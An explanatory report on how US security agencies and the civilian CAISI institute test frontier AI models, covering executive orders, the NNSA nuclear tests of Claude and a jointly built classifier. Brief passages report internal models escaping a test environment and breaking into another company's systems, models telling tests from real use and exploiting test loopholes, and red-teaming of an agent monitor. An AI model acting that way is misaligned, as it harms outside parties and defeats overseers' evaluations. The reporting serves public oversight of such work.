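# National security officials in the review of frontier AI models

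## Why security officials are asked to review AI models

In a national security review of AI, staff from defence, intelligence, nuclear, homeland security or export-control agencies help test a powerful AI model, often before its public release. In the United States, this practice relies mostly on voluntary agreements with the companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the government's nuclear weapons specialists in 2024. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking to warrant early government access. Civilian standards bodies also test AI models, sometimes the same ones.

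Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, from answering chemistry questions to writing software. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses the British government's definition, under which a frontier model must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

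That line moves every time somebody trains a better model, which makes it hard to write into a rule. Several governments therefore based their rules on the computing power used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) became the common threshold for extra scrutiny. Belfield grants that regulating by ability would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Computing power is probably a worse stand-in for ability now, since gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

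### From training to release

A developer makes a model by running huge amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the strength of its connections. Those strengths, called weights, are for practical purposes the model. Anyone who copies them can remove the safety training and run the model without the developer's safeguards, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

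Engineers then spend weeks teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, making it cheaper to run and improving it at important tasks. Meanwhile, the company's staff are already using it, partly to build the next model. This period of internal use lasted about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Delaney and colleagues, and has tended to be shorter for later models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Outsiders know little about who inside a company gets a new model first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that the whole staff does.

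*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls a model "unreleased" if no one, or almost no one, outside its developer can use it. An undisclosed model is one that its developer uses internally without having told outsiders about it. OpenAI's o3 was unreleased but disclosed for about four months, between its announcement in December 2024 and its release. The term "undisclosed models" comes from *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The paper estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

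The developer may next give early access to a limited group of trusted partners, mostly so they can repair their own defences. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI runs a similar programme for cyber defenders. General release comes last, if it happens at all, and Anthropic did not plan one for Mythos Preview. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the model after that.

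In principle, an outsider can test at any of these points, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) found in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly worked through an interface shortly before release. The model stays on the company's machines, and the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Some evaluators get a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. This matters because a refusal is evidence about the safeguard, and almost none about what the model could do for someone who got past it.

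Outside evaluators have only recently gained deeper access to AI companies. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming (trying to defeat) part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI after internal models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved. Neither visit was a government review, but they give some idea of what officials might ask for and how much a company can still withhold from on-site investigators.

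Government testers have mostly examined models just before release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the US standards institute NIST, reports more than 40 evaluations by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), including some of leading models that were still unreleased. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino from the same month, interprets CAISI's agreements as covering only models that a company intends to release. The two accounts can both be right, since a model awaiting launch is unreleased. But if Rosen and Covino are right, a company could keep its strongest model for itself and never have to let anyone test it.

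Even with earlier access, testers could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

### What brings officials in

A trigger is the capability, test result or event that starts a security agency's involvement. The oldest concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with working without it. Developers estimate uplift partly through trials that compare people who use the model with people who don't. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

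Another proposal is to review any model that is more capable than all earlier ones, even if it shows no known danger. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and a review limited to known dangers would miss an unknown one. But a general trigger also covers models whose improvements are harmless. The old computing-power threshold was a version of this idea. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose any model that matches or exceeds their own current best, at any stage of development, though it would initially use the government's hacking tests to make the comparison.

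Hacking ability became the main reason for review in 2026. In 2025, Ortega thought that the AI systems of the time probably posed no threat to national security. Then in April 2026 Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own. By May, according to Rosen and Covino, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, attributes the current set of agencies involved to these developments. The former White House adviser Dean Ball expects a comparable development in biology, though many people doubt that it will come soon. If it does come, other offices will take the lead.

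Early review is also unusually well suited to hacking risks. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks, and defenders can fix a software flaw in days once they learn of it, faster than anyone could protect a population against a new pathogen.

### What officials can do that companies cannot

The case for having security officials, such as spies and weapons scientists, review AI models needs a more specific reason than the severity of the possible harm. Ortega compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, arguing that the worst accidents or attacks in each could kill thousands of people within months. But the US bodies Ortega takes as models for handling such incidents, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, are mostly civilian regulators.

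Part of the reason is legal. Much information about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, a category protected by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and a company's staff may not lawfully see it without clearance. They therefore cannot write the most revealing test questions or tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is accurate enough to be dangerous. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of this information as its reason for going to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Cleared staff can run a classified evaluation on secure systems, where they use secret information or keep the questions or results secret. The argument is weaker for hacking, because Anthropic's own staff recognised what Mythos Preview could do. In that field, intelligence agencies add knowledge of which attackers are active and what they are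 after.

Officials can also use a model to find and fix flaws in the government's own networks before attackers have anything similar. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), builds on this idea. Under the order, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Rosen and Covino add that early access helps only if agencies quickly pass what they learn to the people who run the vulnerable systems. Defenders need to use the model itself rather than just see its test scores, so early access is a much larger request than a safety test.

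A third reason for review is to judge what an adversary would gain by stealing or copying a model. That depends on what the adversary already has, which is a question for intelligence agencies. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. The America First Policy Institute worries most about theft of an undisclosed model, because the thief would then have better hacking tools than those the defenders were using. This argument favors very early review, since a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. It is also the hardest of the three arguments to act on, because, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns, the abilities of the newest unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess.

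### The agencies

Most of the US bodies below appear in Horizon's guide; Britain's institute is the exception.

- The NSA sits within the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of hacking ability.
- CAISI, the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a civilian body in the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements.
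- NNSA oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which have classified facilities and deep CBRN expertise.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends most civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury looks after the security of the financial system and leads a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
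- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads the effort to collect and analyse intelligence on foreign AI.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, administers export controls, which long concerned chips and in June 2026 reached models themselves.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government; Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through it.

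There is disagreement over which part of government should evaluate the models. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency such as CAISI should do it, rather than an intelligence service. The public has a stake in this as well as the companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about who may use these models as quietly moving out of open politics.

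### What companies fear

Giving outside reviewers deep access to a model creates a risk of leaks, because developers have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret and reviewers will see things unrelated to the test. Charnock and colleagues, writing about private evaluators, suggest supervising them, limiting what they take away and imposing a cooling-off period before they can work for a rival. They also record a concern that evaluators will uncover improprieties and create legal trouble for the developer. That concern is probably stronger when the reviewer works for the government. The June order makes access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms, among others, but leaves their content to be settled in the framework.

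Review also takes time. Staff have to prepare access and answer questions, and a launch may have to wait. Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that model performance doubles every four months. By that estimate, even a thirty-day wait is about a quarter of the time performance takes to double.

The government may also want a model for something other than the purpose for which a company supplied it. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government environment or testing the security of classified networks. It also relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in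 Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency that judges a model's hacking ability therefore has its own uses for that ability, although this is not evidence that it has misused a model supplied for review. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over a demand that Claude be available for "all lawful purposes".

Finally, companies fear losing control over whether to release their models. The June order rules out compulsory licensing, but Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argues that the NSA's label is still not voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his complaint that the agency decides through "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest", and only the handover of the model is optional. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models already on the market, so the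 government can restrict models even without compulsory licensing.

### Six questions for each case

Arrangements that all go by the name of "testing" can differ enormously. Six questions bring out the differences:

- What was the trigger: a weapons-related ability, general ability, hacking skill, or some event such as a failed safeguard?
- At what stage did officials arrive, and had anyone outside the company already used the model?
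- What access did they have? Answers through an interface reveal less than a version without safeguards, and neither shows how the company uses the model internally.
- What powers did they hold? Officials may be able only to advise, or they may be able to delay or restrict a release.
- What kept the company's secrets confidential, and the government's?
- What was the result? A changed safeguard, a repaired network or a delayed release counts for more than an announcement that testing took place, though classification can make such results hard for outsiders to confirm.

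## The Commerce Department's testing institute and its classified partners

Under the first American system for reviewing frontier models, companies dealt with a civilian institute in the Commerce Department, while security agencies ran classified tests. The Biden administration set this up in three steps: an executive order in October 2023, testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and a National Security Memorandum in October 2024. President Trump has since revoked the order and the memorandum. The institute has been renamed twice and now has agreements with more companies.

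### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 was the only part of the design that bound companies. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could also do serious harm. The company had to describe its training runs, including planned ones, and the security around them. It also had to report who held the model's weights, what protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests based on NIST guidance.

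Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using tools to influence real or virtual events, and on whether the model could copy or spread itself. A developer that had never tested for biological weapons had no results to report on them. The reporting rules also gave Commerce no way to delay a release, whatever the results were.

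The Secretary of Commerce was responsible for defining which models counted, after consulting the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Security officials thus had some say in the trigger. Until the secretary acted, two thresholds applied:

- 10²⁶ operations of training computation, for any model
- 10²³ operations, for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA

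The second figure is a thousand times lower, presumably because a model that specialises in biology can become dangerous at a much smaller size. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days and 10²³ in under seventeen minutes, though real training runs are much slower.

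The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Presidents have mostly used it to secure supplies, so the order presented the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A test result showing that a model helps with pathogens has little to do with supply, but the Act let Biden impose the duty without waiting for Congress. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents normally use for sanctions, to cover foreigners who rent American cloud computers to train large models.

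Security agencies were mostly assigned studies, none of which gave weapons scientists access to unreleased models. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. It had to consult the Energy Department, AI companies and outside evaluators, then tell the president which types of model might pose such risks and recommend how to oversee them. The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies.

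Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the reporting duty. The rest of the design had always depended on companies' consent.

### The first company agreements

After the 2023 order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, a measurement agency more than 120 years old. The institute's job was to work out how to test AI models and to write guidelines for developers.

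The institute reached its first agreements with companies in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

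Any major new model from the two companies qualified, whether or not anyone suspected it posed a particular danger. This trigger was broader than most later ones, but the institute had no power over what the companies did with its advice.

### Section 3.3 of the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) gave the security agencies their roles. Section 3.3 made the institute the main point of contact between the government and AI developers. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act autonomously. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk. Other agencies would add voluntary classified tests in their own fields.

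The memorandum also separated safety testing from government purchasing. Agencies that wanted to use a model for national security had to evaluate it for that purpose themselves, without the institute. The NSA had a role in both, as a classified tester of models' hacking ability and as a possible user of the same models.

Counting from 24 October 2024, the day Biden signed the memorandum, the main deadlines were these:

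| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of hacking ability |
| 21 February 2025 | Energy Department, mainly NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 22 April 2025 | The institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release; write guidance for developers; develop or recommend benchmarks |
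| 22 April 2025 | Energy Department | Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model |
| 22 May 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025 | The institute and the Energy Department, separately | Send first reports to the president |

All of these dates fell after Biden had left office, so it was up to his successor's officials to carry out the plan.

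The institute had to "pursue" tests of at least two models, subject to the companies' cooperation. It would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the creation of other models with such abilities. The results and any suggested pre-release fixes would go to the president's national security adviser, the developer and, as appropriate, other agencies. Testing two models was a low bar because the institute already had agreements with two leading developers.

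The NSA's AI Security Center had to develop classified tests of how well a model could detect, create or worsen cyber threats. If the NSA or any other agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute, a civilian office, would normally tell the developer. The developer might learn little about the evidence behind the classified finding.

**Nuclear weapons.** The nuclear provisions were the most detailed. NNSA, which was already testing Claude, had to build facilities where it could use Restricted Data and current threat intelligence. It needed automated tests and an interface through which human experts could question a model. It also needed the technical and legal means to move models, including companies' proprietary ones, into those facilities quickly and securely. Such access was much deeper than outside evaluators usually get.

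Once NNSA had a model at the right classification level, the Energy Department had 30 days to complete its initial evaluations. That deadline bound only the government, and a company didn't have to hand over its model or hold back a release while the tests ran. The evaluators had to test the model largely as it was and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or other changes that might make it more capable. Testing a modified model gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

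For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum called for a roadmap before any classified testing programme. The roadmap had to address, among other problems, how to keep other people from mistaking the tests for weapons development. International treaties ban both kinds of weapon, and an experiment that measures how well a model can help design a pathogen may look much like prohibited work. Homeland Security would advise on which tests were feasible and help interpret the results. The Energy Department also had to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests.

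**General ability.** The institute had to develop or recommend ways to measure skill in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. This was the closest the memorandum came to making general ability a trigger for security review. But section 3.3 attached no consequences to a high score, so no security agency had to review a model just because it reasoned better than its predecessors.

The institute had to report to the president at least once a year. Its report had to summarise its findings, say whether developers needed to reduce any risks and whether their fixes had worked, and assess the quality of its own methods. The Energy Department would send the president a separate report on nuclear and radiological risks, which had to recommend any steps needed to stop models from disclosing Restricted Data. Section 3.3 did not provide for public versions of either report.

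Agencies that tested AI systems also had to share their results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. In principle, one civilian office would have all the government's test results. The memorandum was much vaguer about companies' trade secrets, apart from requiring secure transfers to NNSA.

### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden signed the memorandum, the institute announced a group to put these arrangements into practice: the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it, and the founding members were:

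- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

Members would lend their experts and equipment, develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their work would cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The ten participating national laboratories brought expertise beyond weapons design. One of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, announced its participation in December (PNNL, 2024).

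A taskforce like TRAINS probably helps most where one agency understands AI and another understands the weapon. A chemist who writes a bad prompt may misjudge what a model can do, and an AI engineer may be impressed by an answer that would never work in a laboratory. But TRAINS had no power of its own over companies.

It survived the change of administration, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. It was obscure enough then that *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as new.

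### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. With "safety" gone from the name, many observers expected the work to change too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes the expected change as a shift from AI safety to AI acceleration, but reports that the center kept testing models.

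SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reported at the time that CAISI's new instructions were to serve as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, help write guidelines and voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. The 2024 memorandum had already given the institute most of these duties, but they now also rested on a direction from the Commerce Secretary.

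The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was pushed out after four days, according to Axios. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The turnover can't have made it easier for the centre to negotiate with companies or with much larger security agencies.

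In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some have yet to do so, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main contact.

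### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements continued, with updated terms. The announcement came about a month after Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do, and Axios saw it as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST adds three details about access:

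- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.

The last two matter most for security officials. A specialist from another agency can join a CAISI evaluation and, at least in principle, ask questions that contain secret information. NIST's announcement of the 2024 agreements did not mention classified testing or weakened safeguards, although *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms that year.

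According to the same article, the administration disclosed no details of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how many days testers get before a launch, who may keep copies of a model's answers, or whether a company can withdraw when it expects a bad result. The administration also did not disclose what controls it might impose in response to the tests.

CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations includes tests both before and after release, and CAISI may have tested some models more than once, so the total doesn't mean officials had examined 40 unreleased models. It does suggest that testing had become routine, which goes beyond the 2024 memorandum's target of two models.

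### What the testers have published

The public has seen only a small part of this work. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release for abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

CAISI later published evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes how it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks covering hacking, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. CAISI also used PortBench, an internal test that requires a model to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. This was largely a comparison of general ability, of the kind the 2024 memorandum had asked the institute to develop. DeepSeek makes its models' weights public, so CAISI could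 test them without the company's permission and publish the results without exposing an American partner's secrets. These reports help the government follow competition with China, but they are little help in finding out whether pre-release testing has made any American model safer. CAISI's public reports stopped in June 2026, an episode best discussed with Executive Order 14409.

Part of the centre's work on weapons has remained public. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre under a February 2025 research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem has 600 realistic questions whose answers could help either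 a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon.

Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

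This is useful evidence about safeguards, but weaker evidence about uplift. A model's correct answer to a chemistry question may not help a novice much if the novice could have found it in a textbook or would fail at the laboratory work anyway. The centre is also developing a guide to measuring uplift and asked for comments on a draft in November 2026, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

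Scale has not made the DualChem questions public. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, argues that governments need their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones, and a high score is then weak evidence of ability. Scale sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the problem is real. Some secrecy is therefore useful even for tests that contain no classified information.

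### What is still in force

The 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, is no longer legally in force. On 5 June 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". The executive order behind NSM-25 had been revoked more than sixteen months earlier.

The replacement is meant mainly to get the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and to ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system they depend on. It isn't addressed to the Commerce Department and mentions neither CAISI nor TRAINS. It has no counterpart to the test of two models, the 30-day nuclear evaluation, the chemical and biological roadmap, the general reasoning benchmarks or the annual reports on model risks.

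NSPM-11 gave the NSA, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced AI. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and defences against malicious distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of a better one. The NSA's director also had to help produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Both tasks could give NSA staff more contact with frontier models, but mainly to protect those models from theft or check that the government can rely on them. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which may contain further instructions on testing.

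The practical arrangements don't depend on NSM-25. CAISI's role as industry's main contact also comes from the Commerce Secretary, and companies can keep their agreements with it as long as both sides wish. NSPM-11 doesn't change agencies' existing legal authority, so NNSA remains responsible for nuclear weapons information under the Atomic Energy Act and can still test a model that a company offers. TRAINS's status is less clear, because NIST had described it as a way to carry out the 2024 memorandum. It can probably continue as a working group, since agencies rarely need a presidential order to share experts.

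But the agencies no longer have to meet the memorandum's deadlines, and they no longer have a general duty to share test results with CAISI. A future Commerce Secretary could drop CAISI's testing role without asking Congress, and companies could stop cooperating without breaking any law. Several bills from 2026 would give CAISI or another Commerce office powers of its own.

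## Nuclear weapons tests of Claude by the US nuclear security agency

NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum required the agency to develop such tests. The reason to involve security officials was at least as clear as in any other review of a frontier model, because Anthropic's staff cannot legally see much of the relevant information. The work also produced a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to flag worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Outsiders can partly assess this classifier.

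### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified, which now includes most of the science behind ordinary nuclear power stations.

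Most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but on the usual reading of the Act, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1979 the government relied on the doctrine to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

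Like that author, a language model trained on public physics papers might combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published. If an Anthropic employee got Claude to give a correct detail of a bomb's design, the answer could be Restricted Data. The employee would probably have no way to tell, and it would be unclear whether the law allowed them to ask a colleague to check it.

A company can still hire nuclear experts and have them question a model using unclassified knowledge. OpenAI did this for o1, testing whether the model could help, over a long conversation, with steps in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI concluded that o1 with its safeguards could not meaningfully help. But it added that its testers had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited the steps they could assess,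 and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department.

### Inside a Top Secret cloud

NNSA's testers could not type secret questions into the ordinary version of Claude, which runs on commercial servers, so they needed the model on a system approved for secret material. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic arranged this through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs clouds for classified government work. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before.

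The testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that ran until February 2025. They tested whether someone could misuse the models, for example to develop weapons. The public could already use Claude 3 Sonnet, which had been on the market since March 2024, and officials had no power to make Anthropic withdraw or change it.

It isn't public whether the testers used Restricted Data. Top Secret is a level of classification, while Restricted Data is a category with its own rules, and approval to handle one doesn't automatically cover the other. NNSA (2026) did not announce a cloud with "enterprise authorization" for Secret Restricted Data until June 2026, and it described that cloud, also built with Amazon, as the first. A smaller system could have had narrower permission earlier. The agency wants the new cloud for design work, simulation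 and scientific AI projects. Its announcement doesn't mention testing models for risk, but the cloud should make such tests easier.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, citing the sensitivity of the work. The closest thing to a public result came the following month, when Anthropic judged in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that its models did not yet substantially raise national security risks, though they were improving fast in hacking and biology. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether NNSA's experts ever got a dangerous answer from Claude or whether the models merely refused. It is also unclear whether the agency had a version without safeguards, which would have distinguished those two possibilities.

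### A list that NNSA could share

If NNSA had only red-teamed Claude, it would have known more about the model's weaknesses than Anthropic did but could not have explained most of them to the company, because identifying a dangerous answer can reveal the secret information that makes it dangerous.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose policy and safeguards teams used it to build a classifier. The classifier looks for harmful conversations in real time, much as a spam filter looks for junk mail.

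Under this arrangement, the classifier can reflect only the knowledge that NNSA was willing to share. If a question looks like routine metallurgy to most engineers but alarms a weapons designer for a secret reason, NNSA may have had to leave that sign off the list, or describe it so broadly that it would also cover students' questions. The most expert users, who know how to ask for one harmless-looking piece at a time, are probably the hardest to catch.

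### Invented conversations

The two sides then had to find out whether the classifier worked, but each held data it could not share with the other. NNSA's data was classified, and Anthropic's came from real conversations with users, whose privacy it had to protect.

They used synthetic data, meaning examples written for the purpose. It worked as follows:

1. NNSA supplied some example prompts that it could share.
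2. Anthropic used these to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

Anthropic kept users' conversations inside the company. NNSA's experts could use everything they knew when judging a prompt without having to disclose secrets, because they told Anthropic little more than whether the label was right. Anthropic describes bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company as harder than the technical work.

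The same method could help in other fields where the government holds secret information and a company holds user conversations. Its weakness is that people tend to invent clear-cut test cases. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were more clearly harmful or harmless than the conversations in its real traffic.

### What "zero false positives" can and cannot show

In August 2025 Anthropic published the results of the preliminary test. The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts it was meant to flag and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

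The classifier labelled 5.2% of the harmful prompts benign and made no other errors. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported the reverse, that the tool had mislabelled harmless conversations as harmful, but Axios later corrected the story.

These percentages imply that about 27% of the test prompts were benign. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and those errors made up 3.8% of all prompts. Harmful prompts were therefore about 73% of the total (3.8 / 5.2).

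The counts must also be whole numbers, so the smallest test of more than 300 prompts that fits the published percentages would have had 312 to 319 prompts. In that test, the classifier would have missed 12 of about 230 harmful prompts and correctly passed between 79 and 90 benign ones. A test of about 340 prompts with 13 misses would also fit, and would hardly change what follows. All of these counts are reconstructed from the published percentages.

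By the usual statistical standard, a perfect score on only 85 benign prompts is compatible with a classifier that wrongly flags up to about 3.5% of benign conversations, or one in 29. A classifier with that false-positive rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 85, since (1 − 0.035)⁸⁵ ≈ 0.05. Similarly, 12 misses out of 230 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 9%.

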